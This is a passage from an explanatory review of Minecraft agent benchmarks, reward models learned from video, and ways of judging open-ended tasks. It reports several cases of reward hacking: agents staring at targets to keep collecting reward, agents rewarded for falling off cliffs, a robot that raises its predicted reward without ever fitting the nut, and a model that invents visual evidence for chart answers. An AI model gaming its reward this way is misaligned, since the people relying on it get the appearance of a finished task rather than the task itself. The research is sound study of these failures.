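Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) object in *MINEEXPLORER* that success in Minecraft benchmarks depends partly on knowing the game's rules, many of which have no counterpart outside it. For example, an agent can't work out from common sense that a nether portal requires a frame of obsidian lit with flint and steel. If it fails to build one, it may be bad at exploring or may just not know the rule.

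How much this matters depends on the benchmark's purpose. Fan and colleagues wanted agents to learn from what players have written and recorded, so MineDojo is partly meant to test knowledge of Minecraft. The objection is stronger against using Minecraft scores to measure how well an agent would explore an unfamiliar environment.

Ju and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, whether a person who had never played Minecraft could work out how to do each of 3,382 atomic tasks from MCU. They kept the 1,497 tasks (44%) for which the model answered yes. The prompt's examples of common sense included "build a house" and "hunt a sheep", and its examples of game knowledge included building a nether portal and brewing a healing potion.

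The filter isn't strict. The prompt also classes "mine diamond ore" as common sense because it resembles mining any other ore. But as Zheng and colleagues point out, a wooden pickaxe can't mine diamonds, and a newcomer couldn't know that.

Ju and colleagues then combined the remaining tasks into chains of up to four, in which an earlier task has to be complete before a later one is possible. They define each chain as

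τ = (q, s₀, G_τ, M_τ)

where q is the instruction, s₀ the starting state, G_τ a graph of which tasks depend on which, and M_τ a set of *milestones*, one for each task, that a program can check. The instruction leaves out some of the necessary steps. It might ask for a block without mentioning that the agent first has to prepare a tool to mine it.

Five copies of Claude Opus 4.6 with different roles designed the tasks. One chose the atomic tasks and wrote the instruction, one built the scene, one wrote the milestones, one looked for hidden reliance on game knowledge, and one checked the structure. They produced 1,039 tasks, and human reviewers accepted 813 of them, or 78%. Acceptance fell from 89% for single tasks to 66% for chains of four. When a single model did all the work, reviewers accepted only 44% of the tasks.

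The milestones are simple checks, such as whether the agent has a given item, whether it is close to a target and facing it, or how many blocks of some type are inside a given box. The scene's designer decides where everything goes, so a program can check a "find" task directly. MineDojo's two search tasks would become programmatic if the ocean or portal were at a known position, and the carpet task would become largely programmatic if a rule counted the carpets inside a box. For "build a house", though, such a rule could only count blocks, so a heap of planks in the right place would pass.

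Ju and colleagues tested 18 models that can process images, giving each three minutes of game time per task. The table shows how often the best two reached the final goal. The last column is a calculation of how often Claude Opus 4.6 would reach that goal if it completed each task in a chain as often as it completed single tasks.

| Tasks in the chain | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Expected for Claude Opus 4.6 |
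|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.7% | 74.2% | 77.7% |
| 2 | 32.7% | 28.7% | 60.4% |
| 3 | 20.7% | 15.2% | 46.9% |
| 4 | 12.3% | 8.4% | 36.4% |

Longer chains offer more chances to fail, but the results are much lower than this alone would produce. The chains themselves seem to add difficulty, perhaps because the agent must work out the missing steps or find the next target after moving away from the start. A shortage of time is a less likely explanation, since Claude Opus 4.6 used an average of 107 of the 1,800 available steps when it completed a chain. Among the failures that people examined, the most common was getting lost or failing to reach the target.

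Memory also affected performance, as expected when an agent sees only part of the world. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 23.0% of all tasks with one stored image and 41.1% with the last 20. Its completion rate fell to 37.6% with 50 images, possibly because old views distracted it.

Ju and colleagues didn't test the same models on the tasks they had removed, so we can't tell how much knowledge of the game had affected earlier scores. But in the experiments, models from early 2026 often failed at chains of tasks even when they didn't need most of the specialised knowledge and a program could check every step.

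## Training on a reward learned from video: MineCLIP

Few MineDojo tasks have a hand-written dense reward. Fan and colleagues wanted one reward function that would accept any English instruction, so they trained MineCLIP on videos in which players talk about what they are doing. MineCLIP scores how well the last 16 frames on the agent's screen match a sentence.

### From narrated video to a score

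Fan and colleagues trained MineCLIP on 640,000 short video clips, each paired with the words the player spoke at about the same time. To find the clips, they searched the YouTube transcripts for the names of Minecraft's creatures, blocks and items. They extended each match into a passage of 16 to 77 tokens (words or parts of words), picked a random moment within it, and cut out 8 to 16 seconds of video around that moment. The words may not describe what is on screen, since a player may talk about sheep while digging a tunnel.

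The model builds on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. It has three parts:

- A *text encoder* turns the sentence into an embedding, which is a list of 512 numbers.
- A *frame encoder* turns each of 16 frames from the clip into an embedding of the same length.
- A *temporal aggregator* combines the 16 frame embeddings into one embedding for the whole clip.

Fan and colleagues started from CLIP's text and image encoders and retrained only the last two layers of each. They tried two aggregators. One averages the frame embeddings, which is fast but ignores their order, so a clip of an agent walking up to a cow gets the same score when played backwards. The other is a small transformer network, which can take the order into account.

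Training uses a *contrastive* objective called InfoNCE, which rewards the model for picking out the right text for each clip. Jiang and colleagues, who later improved on MineCLIP, write it as

NCE(z_v, z_t) = exp(z_v · z_t⁺ / λ) / Σ exp(z_v · z / λ)

Here z_v is the clip's embedding, z_t⁺ is the embedding of its own text, and the sum runs over that text and the texts of the other clips in the same training batch. The dot product measures similarity, and the temperature λ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the fraction. Suppose there are four texts, the clip's similarity is 0.35 to its own text and 0.20 to each of the others, and λ is 0.1. The fraction is then e^3.5 / (e^3.5 + 3e^2) ≈ 0.60. Training pushes this fraction towards 1, along with the corresponding fraction for picking the right clip for a text.

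Most of the wrong texts in a batch are probably unrelated to the video, so the model can often pick the right one by recognising a cow, without having to distinguish milking the cow from standing beside it.

To score an agent, MineCLIP makes the same comparison between the latest 16 frames and a list of task prompts. P_G is the probability it gives to the agent's instruction, G. If G is "shear a sheep", the other prompts might be "milk a cow", "hunt a sheep" and "hunt a cow". P_G therefore measures whether the clip looks more like shearing than like the alternatives, not whether any shearing has happened. P_G also depends on which alternatives the researchers choose. *RL-GPT* (2024), which combines reinforcement learning with agents that write code, used 31 other MineDojo prompts as the alternatives.

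### Two reward formulas

Fan and colleagues turn P_G into a reward in two ways. The first, DIRECT, is

r = max(P_G − 1/N_T, 0)

where N_T is the number of prompts, including the agent's own. Random guessing among four prompts would give each a probability of 0.25, so a P_G of 0.60 pays 0.35 and a P_G of 0.20 pays nothing. The second formula, DELTA, pays for the change in the score since the previous step:

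rₜ = P_G,t − P_G,t−1

The table compares them for an agent that has to find a nether portal, finds one, and then stands still looking at it. The probabilities are invented.

| Step | What the agent does | P_G | DIRECT | DELTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | faces away from the portal | 0.20 | 0 | – |
| 1 | turns towards it | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 2 | has it in full view | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 3 | stares | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0 |
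| 4 | stares | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0 |

With DIRECT, an agent receives another 0.35 for every further step of staring, and Fan and colleagues did see agents stare at an object without moving closer. DELTA gives no reward for this. Without discounting, its rewards add up to the final score minus the first, here 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40, however long the agent stays. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Fan and colleagues used, rises and falls in P_G don't cancel exactly. An agent that raises P_G by 0.3 and lets it fall again ten steps later keeps a net reward of about 0.03.

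Fan and colleagues used DIRECT for the animal and monster tasks and DELTA for the four creative tasks. Staring may be less of a problem with animals because they wander off, so an agent has to follow them to keep its reward. The published comparison covers only the four animal tasks, where DIRECT was far better. Its success rates were 64.5% on milking cows, 12.1% on shearing sheep, 83.5% on hunting cows and 8.1% on hunting sheep, while DELTA reached 7.6%, 1.8%, 0.0% and 0.0%. Fan and colleagues report that DELTA works better for static objects but give no figures for this.

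They also tried using P_G as the reward without subtracting the chance level. Success fell to 8.6% for milking and 0.0% for hunting cows. They subtracted the chance level because they considered probabilities below it too uncertain to use. The subtraction may also help because, without it, the agent receives about 0.25 per step whatever it looks at. With a discount factor of 0.99, those future rewards are worth up to 25 in total, and the agent loses them when it succeeds and the attempt ends.

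### Training the policy

The policy receives the embedding of the instruction, the current image, the agent's position and direction, the surrounding blocks and the agent's last action. Fan and colleagues trained it with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected, but only by a limited amount per update. With their settings, if the old policy attacked with probability 0.10 and attacking turned out better than expected, raising the probability above 0.12 would not improve the training objective any further.

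MineCLIP has 150 million parameters and must produce a score at every step, so each attempt takes a lot of computation. Fan and colleagues therefore reused good attempts through *self-imitation*. They stored every successful attempt, along with failed ones whose total reward was unusually high for that task. After every 100,000 steps, they trained the policy to predict the stored actions, with successful attempts more likely to be selected. This made learning faster and more stable, but the policy can also learn to imitate a failed attempt if MineCLIP scores it too highly.

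PPO explores by choosing actions at random, and in a single step the agent could swing the camera by up to 60 degrees. Its video therefore jerked about in a way that human gameplay rarely does, which made MineCLIP's scores much less reliable. Fan and colleagues added a penalty for action probabilities that differ from those of the previous two steps. The smoother behaviour also helped the agent explore, because some tasks need several attacks in a row.

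### Results on the programmatic tasks

Fan and colleagues trained one agent on the four animal tasks and another on four monster tasks. The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs. "Success only" refers to the sparse reward.

| Task | MineCLIP, transformer | MineCLIP, average | Hand-written reward | Success only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk cow | 64.5% | 6.5% | 62.8% | 0.0% |
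| Hunt cow | 83.5% | 0.0% | 48.3% | 0.3% |
| Shear sheep | 12.1% | 0.6% | 52.3% | 0.0% |
| Hunt sheep | 8.1% | 0.0% | 41.9% | 0.3% |
| Combat spider | 80.5% | 60.1% | 87.5% | 47.8% |
| Combat zombie | 47.3% | 72.3% | 49.8% | 8.8% |
| Combat zombie pigman | 1.6% | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.0% |
| Combat enderman | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Except in the creative tasks, MineCLIP's agents received the true success signal as well as the learned reward. Those results therefore show that MineCLIP can guide an agent towards a goal that a program can already detect, which is the second of reward's two jobs, but not that it can define the goal by itself. MineCLIP's contribution was large for the cow and zombie tasks, as the comparison with the sparse reward shows. In the creative tasks, MineCLIP was the only reward, but it was also used to judge the results.

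Agents trained with rewards from the original CLIP, which had not been trained on Minecraft videos, succeeded 0.0% of the time on all eight tasks. The sparse reward alone did better against spiders and zombies. Fan and colleagues suspect that Minecraft's blocky animals look so unlike real ones that CLIP's scores misled the agents.

Fan and colleagues call MineCLIP competitive with the hand-written rewards, citing a paired test over the eight tasks with a p-value of 0.40. A p-value that high means only that the test found no clear difference, and eight tasks are too few to rule out a large one. The transformer version averaged 7.4 percentage points worse than the hand-written rewards. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the same eight pairs runs from about 27 points worse to 12 points better. The average includes a large gain for hunting cows and large losses on both sheep tasks.

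Fan and colleagues later trained a single agent to imitate successful attempts from all 12 tasks. It sheared sheep 73.5% of the time and milked cows 91.5% of the time, but its success at hunting cows fell to 46.8%. Despite their low score for shearing, the agents trained directly on the reward had evidently succeeded often enough during training to provide good examples, but had not learned to repeat those successes reliably.

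A learned reward should be most useful for instructions that nobody has prepared for. The 12-task agent almost never succeeded at the new instructions "hunt pig" and "harvest spider string" until it was trained further, with only about 5% as many samples as in the original training. MineCLIP could score the new instructions without being modified, so the reward model generalised much better than the policy did.

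### Paying for progress instead of presence

Jiang and colleagues found that MineCLIP gives a similarly high reward whenever the target is in view. The reward barely rises as the agent gets closer, so it is a poor guide for chasing a fleeing animal. With the released MineCLIP, agents trained to hunt chickens tended to keep looking at the sky. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to videos whose narration doesn't match the picture.

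CLIP4MC changes both the data and the training used for MineCLIP. Its dataset has 640,000 clips, made by transcribing the audio again with better speech recognition, cutting the videos where the scene changes, and keeping only clips in which the named object is clearly visible. Its training uses the target's size on the screen as a proxy for progress, since a cow looks bigger when it is closer.

They first tried to give clips with small targets less weight, but this failed because the model still learned to separate right pairs from wrong ones. What worked was to mislabel some pairs on purpose. During training, they swap the right clip for a random wrong one with probability

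P_swap = 0.5 × max(0, 1 − target area / (τ × image area))

where τ sets the size above which no swaps occur. If τ were 10%, a cow filling 2% of the image would lead to a swap 40% of the time, and one filling 10% or more never would. The model therefore learns to be less confident about distant targets. The correlation between reward and cow size rose to 0.81, from 0.62 for the released MineCLIP.

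Jiang and colleagues also trained MineCLIP on their cleaned videos to separate the effect of the data from the effect of the swaps. Each success rate is an average over four runs.

| Task | Released MineCLIP | MineCLIP on cleaned data | CLIP4MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 84.1% | 84.4% | 84.5% |
| Shear wool | 73.2% | 71.6% | 74.6% |
| Combat a spider | 82.7% | 75.4% | 85.8% |
| Combat a zombie | 57.4% | 63.6% | 70.4% |
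| Hunt a cow | 11.6% | 17.3% | 39.8% |
| Hunt a sheep | 28.5% | 33.0% | 45.9% |
| Hunt a pig | 1.5% | 14.1% | 30.6% |
| Hunt a chicken | 0.0% | 15.3% | 26.1% |

The average success rate over the four hunts rose from 10% to 20% with the cleaned data and to 36% with the swaps. The other tasks changed little, perhaps because they involve no long chase. These figures aren't directly comparable with Fan and colleagues' results, because the two groups used different prompts and training settings. With the released MineCLIP, Jiang and colleagues' agents were good at shearing and poor at hunting cows, nearly the reverse of the original result, so the success rates seem to depend heavily on such details.

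CLIP4MC's improvement comes from estimating from pixels roughly what the hand-written rewards calculated from lidar. *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) goes further and bases its reward on locating the target in the image. This reward beat MineCLIP's at milking and shearing, did about as well at chopping trees, and tracked the distance to the target more closely. Neither method would help much with "build a house", which has no target to approach.

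Another remedy is to limit how often the agent is rewarded. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) smooths MineCLIP's score over 50 steps and gives a reward only when the smoothed score reaches a new maximum for the attempt. Like the record of the agent's closest approach in the hand-written cow reward, this stops the agent from collecting repeated rewards by staring at the same object.

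### Events in the wrong order

Even a model that can take the order of frames into account may not learn to do so. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested CLIP and X-CLIP, a similar model for video, after training them further on expert play. They reversed recordings, joined two recordings in the wrong order, cut off the second half of a task, and inserted "do not" into the instruction. The models still gave high scores, although the behaviour no longer matched the instruction. An agent told to shear a sheep and then return to the house might therefore get a high score for returning to the house first.

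*Test of Time* (2023) deals with this by adding examples in reversed order to the contrastive training, which the model has to distinguish from the originals. *Video-Language Critic* (2024), a reward model for robots, instead adds an objective that requires the score to rise over the course of a successful video. Much newer models still have this weakness. *The Shape of Time* (2026) shows Alibaba's Qwen3.5 making mistakes about which way a child turns when a video runs backwards.

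### When agents exploit the reward

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. A learned reward is prone to this because the agent searches for any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that the reward model scores too highly.

Rewards for failures, called false positives, do more harm than missed successes. Suppose an untrained agent succeeds in one attempt in 1,000, and the reward model rewards every success but also 5% of failures. About 98% of the rewards then go to failures. A model that misses half of the successes but rewards no failures gives fewer rewards, but all of them go to successes.

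Huang and colleagues tested this difference by deliberately corrupting a reward. Adding small false rewards hurt learning more than removing some correct ones. When they computed rewards with real models in three games, average scores were 41% and 49% below those of an agent that sought only novelty. An agent with neither kind of extra reward scored 28% below the novelty-seeking agent. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a platform game, agents earned rewards for falling off cliffs.

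Their solution gives a reward only once, when the reward model's score exceeds a strict threshold. It also reduces the reward for any instruction that the model seems to score as fulfilled all the time. With one of the two reward models they tested, this raised the agent's score from 12.4 to 37.5 in a navigation game but lowered it from 9.4 to 8.0 in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft.

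### Vision-language models as rewards

Since MineCLIP, many researchers have replaced similarity scores with general vision-language models, which can answer questions about a video. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) uses the Gemini model as a "universal reward function" for an agent that plays many video games. Gemini scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, giving credit for completing the task and for avoiding unnecessary actions. The team adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of attempts, and counted a score of 50 or more as success.

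The agent was then trained this way in ASKA, a Viking survival game it had not trained on before. At first it succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training on its own scored attempts, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average was higher than that of experienced players. But Gemini supplied both the training reward and these scores, so the scores could also have risen because the agent had learned to do what Gemini rates highly. A separate test, in which a person gave the instructions, is more convincing. After training on tasks that Gemini had invented, the agent got much further through the game's sequence of tools and buildings than the original agent had, and built a shelter within an hour.

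*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of such rewards directly. In its test, 22 models scored 2,831 videos of robots from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect), and their scores were compared with reference scores, which people had checked. No model did well on every kind of robot and scene. GPT-5 mini, the best general model, was off by 0.69 points on average. The paper's own much smaller model, RoboReward 8B, was off by 0.67.

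Robot datasets consist mostly of successes, so Lee and colleagues added artificial failures to the training examples for RoboReward. They made these by pairing a successful video with a different instruction or by cutting it off early. Training a smaller version of the model without the artificial failures raised its average error from 0.85 to 1.45.

They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks with three sources of reward. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

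| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google robotics model, had an average error of 0.91 on the benchmark. A difference of about a quarter of a point in average error therefore accompanied a large difference in what the robot learned. In simulation, too, more accurate reward models led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

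*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) gives a clear example of reward hacking. A simulated robot had to fit a nut onto a peg, and its only reward came from a vision-language model that assessed whether it had succeeded. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The model often classified attempts as successful too early, for instance when the robot had only picked up the nut.

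Their remedy is to rewrite the instruction before training begins. A second model proposes new wordings, and each is tested on a few demonstrations, cut off at every possible point. The method keeps the wording with the highest value of

(share of failures it rejects) + 0.01 × (share of successes it accepts)

For a can-moving task, the original wording accepted every success but also 26.1% of the failures, for a value of 0.749. The best new wording accepted 68.8% of the successes and no failures, for a value of 1.007. A wording that rejects everything would have a value of 1.000, and the search can get stuck there, so Gumbsch and colleagues run the search several times. Robots trained with the new wordings did better in simulation. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, success rates matched those from a hand-written success check.

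Errors in a learned reward spread to everything trained on it, so *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on a vision-language model's preferences between behaviours, though these preferences can also be wrong. Reward errors also cause problems outside robotics and games. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that learned to give the right answer about a chart while inventing the visual evidence for it.

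Rewriting the instruction also has a drawback. Gumbsch and colleagues found that some of the best wordings described the scene incorrectly, such as by calling a blue stick a "red stick", because they matched how the model interpreted the image. They warn that such wordings may fit only the few demonstrations used to choose them and may fail if the visual conditions change. A person can still give the robot an ordinary instruction, but the reward comes from a different sentence, chosen to suit the reward model.

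## How success is judged when no rule defines it

Evaluating an agent means checking its finished attempts against the instruction a person gave, whatever reward the agent learned from. A program can do this for "get some wool", but "build a house" needs a judge to decide whether the attempt succeeded. This judgment is written f(trajectory, l), where l is the instruction.

Researchers working with Minecraft have used people, MineCLIP and general vision-language models to judge success. They test the automatic judges against human judgments, even though people often disagree with each other.

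### People comparing videos

BASALT, a competition that began in 2021, relies on human judges. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, chose four Minecraft tasks because they expected the rewards to be hard to write. The tasks are to find a cave, to make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, to pen two farm animals next to a village house, and to build a new house in the style of the village without damaging anything. Each task consists of a paragraph of English and a simulator with no reward function. Minecraft has no camera, so the agent originally threw a snowball to mark when it took the picture.

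Shah and colleagues saw no way to avoid human judges, since any other measure would probably require a formal specification, which these tasks lack. The judges read the task description and look at examples of good and bad attempts. They then watch videos of two agents in the same test world and decide which did better.

The 2022 instructions for the house also include a short tour, in which the agent turns slowly so that all the walls and the roof are visible. Without the tour, which doesn't improve the house itself, a judge might see only the wall the agent happened to be facing.

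Judges compare attempts because scoring them one at a time is hard. For example, it is easier to say which of two half-built houses is better than to score each one. In *BEDD*, a dataset of BASALT demonstrations and judgements, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) ask how to score an agent that completes only part of a task, and how to keep that score consistent with other agents' scores.

### From comparisons to ratings

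Comparisons still have to become numbers before they can rank a dozen agents. The usual approach assumes that each attempt has some hidden quality R, and that the judge usually prefers the better attempt but sometimes makes mistakes. Shah and colleagues give a formula of this type, which contestants could use to simulate a human judge:

P(τ₁ beats τ₂) = exp(βR(τ₁)) / (exp(βR(τ₁)) + exp(βR(τ₂)))

The number β controls how reliably the judge picks the better attempt. With β = 1, an attempt whose quality is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose quality is higher by 3 wins 95% of the time. A rating system estimates quality from the wins and losses.

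BASALT rates agents with TrueSkill, which stores an estimate of each agent's skill and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. A win raises the winner's estimate and lowers the loser's. An agent's estimate changes more when the result is surprising or when the estimate is uncertain. Elo, the older system from chess, doesn't track uncertainty, which is one reason Milani and colleagues prefer TrueSkill. The uncertainty measure also helps the organisers choose the most informative pairs of agents to compare.

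The organisers then put the four tasks on a common scale. If x is an agent's estimated skill on a task, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of these estimates across all agents, its score is

(x − m) / max(s, 1)

Dividing by at least 1 prevents tiny differences from looking large when all the agents performed about equally well on a task. The table gives some of the 2022 scores from *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023). GoUp and UniTeam were the two best teams, and the baseline is a behaviour-cloning agent that the organisers supplied.

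| Agent | Average | House | Animal pen | Waterfall | Cave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert player 2 | 2.43 | 2.34 | 2.46 | 2.42 | 2.52 |
| Expert player 1 | 2.17 | 2.28 | 2.52 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 1.11 | 0.28 | 1.21 | 0.31 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.10 | 0.56 |
| Baseline | −0.32 | −0.42 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.43 |
| Random actions | −1.35 | −1.16 | −1.14 | −1.29 | −1.80 |

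The human players were far ahead on every task. But the scores only compare agents with one another, so we can't tell from GoUp's 1.11 for the house how often it built one. Scores from different years also aren't comparable. A team called KAIROS had the highest average in 2021, at 0.67, according to the *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), and a team of the same name averaged −0.36 in 2022. It may have done worse or faced stronger opponents. Including the same human players and the same random agent every year would make such comparisons easier.

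The judges also see only what an agent does, not how it was built to do it. GoUp's programmers wrote fixed routines for building pillars, walls and doors, and used trained networks mainly to recognise things such as animals and flat ground. The high score for its house is therefore weak evidence that an agent can learn to build one from human feedback, which was the purpose of the competition. The organisers allowed hand-written routines but gave separate prizes for interesting research.

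### What human judgement costs

In 2022 the organisers recruited judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Judges needed a long record of accepted work and had to pass a quiz about Minecraft. They also had to explain each choice in writing, which helped the organisers find people who weren't paying attention. Milani and colleagues discarded 417 poor answers and kept 3,049 from 65 judges.

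Even careful judges often couldn't choose between two agents, and called a draw in 28% of comparisons for the cave, 31% for the waterfall and 44% for both the animal pen and the house. The figure was 80% in 2021. The agents had improved since then, but the organisers had also switched from a small group of contractors to Mechanical Turk for the judging, so the cause of the drop is unclear. A draw can also mean either that both agents did well or that neither did anything useful.

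The 2022 judgements cost $14,849, or $4.87 per usable comparison and about $870 for each of the 17 agents, including the human players. Shah and colleagues had estimated about $100 per submission and considered even that too much to pay before the competition ended, so contestants had to compare one another's agents until then.

For this money, the organisers also got answers to at least five more specific questions per comparison, such as which player seemed more human. These answers can explain a result. For example, GoUp created waterfalls nearly as often as the human players, but it chose worse locations and took worse pictures, which a simple check for a waterfall would have missed. The answers can also reveal careless judges. An agent that acts at random should do badly on everything except avoiding damage to the village, so Milani and colleagues suggest checking its scores first.

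Human judges have weaknesses too. Shah and colleagues point out that a second group of judges would never reproduce the scores exactly, and that judges may give too much weight to unimportant features. They didn't consider this bias a serious problem for the competition, because contestants were supposed to build what the judges would like. In practical use, they say, someone would have to check that the judges' preferences match what is valuable.

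### MineCLIP with a threshold

Fan and colleagues wanted a cheaper way to judge MineDojo's creative tasks, so they scored attempts with MineCLIP and counted an attempt as a success if its average score was above a threshold.

To set the threshold, they had people collect 100 successful and 100 failed attempts at each task. They then used *K-means clustering* to divide the 200 averages into two groups, so that each average is as close as possible to the mean of its group. The threshold lies halfway between the two means. If the lower group had a mean of 0.1 and the upper group 0.5, every attempt averaging above 0.3 would count as a success.

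They measured how well these verdicts matched the human labels with the *F1 score*,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of successes that the judge recognises, FP the number of failures that it passes, and FN the number of successes that it rejects. A perfect judge gets 1, or 100 when written as a percentage. A judge that passes everything would get 66.7 on a set with equal numbers of successes and failures, so scores near that level mean little.

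The next table shows MineCLIP's F1 scores on four creative tasks, followed by the success rates, calculated using MineCLIP, of agents trained with different rewards. All figures come from the version of MineCLIP with a transformer.

| Task | F1 against people | Agents trained on MineCLIP, transformer | Agents trained on MineCLIP, average | Agents trained on the original CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
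| Find a nether portal | 98.7 | 37.4% | 89.8% | 26.3% |
| Find an ocean | 100.0 | 33.4% | 54.3% | 9.9% |
| Dig a hole | 99.4 | 91.6% | 88.1% | 0.0% |
| Put carpets on the floor | 97.4 | 97.6% | 98.8% | 0.0% |

The single agent trained on all 12 tasks scored 99.1%, 95.1%, 85.8% and 96.5% on these four. The separately trained agents were much less consistent at finding things. The transformer version's success rate at finding the ocean had a standard deviation of 45.6 percentage points across three training runs, so some runs probably succeeded nearly always and others hardly ever.

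The main problem with these success rates is that MineCLIP also provided the agents' only reward. If MineCLIP gives high scores to a view of a lake when the instruction is to find an ocean, an agent trained on those scores could learn to find lakes and be counted as successful. The comparison with the original CLIP is particularly unfair, because those agents were trained on CLIP's scores but evaluated with MineCLIP.

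The agents don't seem to have simply learned to fool their judge, though. If that were easy, agents trained on the transformer version should have scored highest, since the same model judged them, but they did much worse at finding portals than agents trained on the averaging version. This is only mildly reassuring, because both versions learned from the same videos and may make the same mistakes.

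The check against human labels is better evidence. An F1 of 97.4 corresponds to about five errors in 200 attempts. If a judge passes none of 100 failed attempts, its true error rate on failures of that kind is probably below about 3%. The threshold was set on the same attempts used to test it, which inflates the result, but only slightly, because the clustering didn't use the labels.

However, agents trained on MineCLIP may fail in ways that don't appear among the 100 failures. The best check would be to have people label a sample of the trained agents' own attempts. The clustering also works only if the attempts include both successes and failures. Given 200 failures, it would still divide them into two groups and label the better group successful.

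An ocean, a portal, a hole and a carpet are all easy to recognise on the screen. Fan and colleagues also tested MineCLIP on five more complex tasks, using 50 labelled YouTube clips for each and a set of negative examples. The transformer version's F1 score was 95.9 for riding a minecart, 91.4 for building a fence, 85.0 for a swimming pool and 78.7 for a farm. For building a house, it scored 63.7 and the averaging version scored 37.4. If half the clips were negative examples, labelling every clip a success would have scored 66.7, higher than either version.

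Those clips also came from human players, so even the good scores show only that MineCLIP can recognise people building a fence or a pool. Judging agents also requires recognising failed attempts, such as a structure that looks like a house but has no entrance, and nobody tested MineCLIP on those.

### GPT-4V as a critic

MineCLIP was a poor choice for Zhang and colleagues because they needed to judge buildings. They instead used GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, and told it that it was "a critic with high aesthetic ability". It received an instruction and screenshots of finished buildings, and judged them on correctness, complexity, quality and functionality. It chose the better of two buildings, and also scored each building out of 10 on each criterion.

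This judge sees only the final result, which suits an instruction such as "a pyramid in Minecraft built of sandstone". It is less suited to judging functionality, because a screenshot from outside may not show whether a house has rooms or is solid.

To test GPT-4V, Zhang and colleagues collected 49 questionnaires in which people made the same judgements. Four agents each built something for each of 20 instructions, giving six pairs of buildings per instruction and 120 in all. GPT-4V chose the same building as the majority of people in 75 pairs (62.5%). When the researchers used the overall scores to pick the better building, GPT-4V agreed with people 67% of the time. For single criteria, agreement ranged from 52% to 71%.

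Guessing would produce about 50% agreement. A guesser would match 75 or more of 120 pairs less than 1% of the time, so GPT-4V probably did better than chance, but not much better. Its true rate of agreement plausibly lies between roughly 54% and 71%, and the range is wider if we account for each building appearing in three pairs. The lowest figure, 52%, is about the same as guessing.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that evaluation by vision-language models is reliable. Their results support this more for ranking agents than for judging single buildings. People and GPT-4V ranked the same two agents first and second, and disagreed only about third and fourth place. Averaging over 20 instructions helps because some of the errors cancel. If one agent were better on every instruction and the judge were right 62.5% of the time, independently, the judge would have about an 80% chance of favouring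 the better agent on most of the 20 instructions. The agreement on first and second place is still limited evidence, since a random ordering of four agents would match people's top two, in order, one time in 12.

It would also help to know how often one person agreed with the majority of the others, which the reported figures don't include. If that rate were 65%, GPT-4V would be about as good as a typical person, but at 90% it would be a poor substitute for one.

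The rankings show no sign that GPT-4V favours agents built on GPT-4. Three of the four agents used GPT-4 or GPT-4V to write the code that placed the blocks, and the fourth used a behaviour-cloning policy. People ranked the fourth agent last, but GPT-4V ranked it above the simplest GPT-4 agent. GPT-4V could still be biased towards the building on the left or the right of the picture. Showing each pair in both orders would detect this, but Zhang and colleagues don't mention doing so.

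### AutoEval and its generated criteria

Zheng and colleagues built a more elaborate judge, AutoEval, for their MCU benchmark. It uses GPT-4o in two stages.

In the first stage, GPT-4o reads the instruction and writes criteria under six headings: task progress, action control (avoiding irrelevant actions), material usage, efficiency, error recognition and creative attempts. In the second, it receives the criteria and every 30th frame of the video, or one image every 1.5 seconds at 20 frames per second. For each heading, it must cite evidence from the video before choosing a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. In early tests, GPT-4o did noticeably worse without the criteria.

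The example that GPT-4o receives for "build a house" lists four walls, a roof and a door under task progress. This is very close to the short rule that would reject a round house. GPT-4o can apply these criteria more flexibly than a program would, but they still narrow an open-ended request towards a typical house. Other headings include criteria that the instruction doesn't mention. In the example for "dig three holes and fill one", the agent gets credit for creativity if it digs with different tools.

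The scoring prompt also settles questions that the instruction leaves open. In a task of the form "a and b or c", GPT-4o averages the scores for a and b, then takes the higher of that average and the score for c. This treats the task as "(a and b) or c" rather than "a and (b or c)", and it gives half marks to an agent that does only a. The prompt also excludes materials that were in the agent's inventory at the start from counting as progress. Without this rule, a judge might give an agent credit for planks it started with.

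AutoEval is much cheaper than people. For 30 samples, Zheng and colleagues found it 8.1 times as cost-effective and 4.8 times as fast.

### What the 91.5% measures

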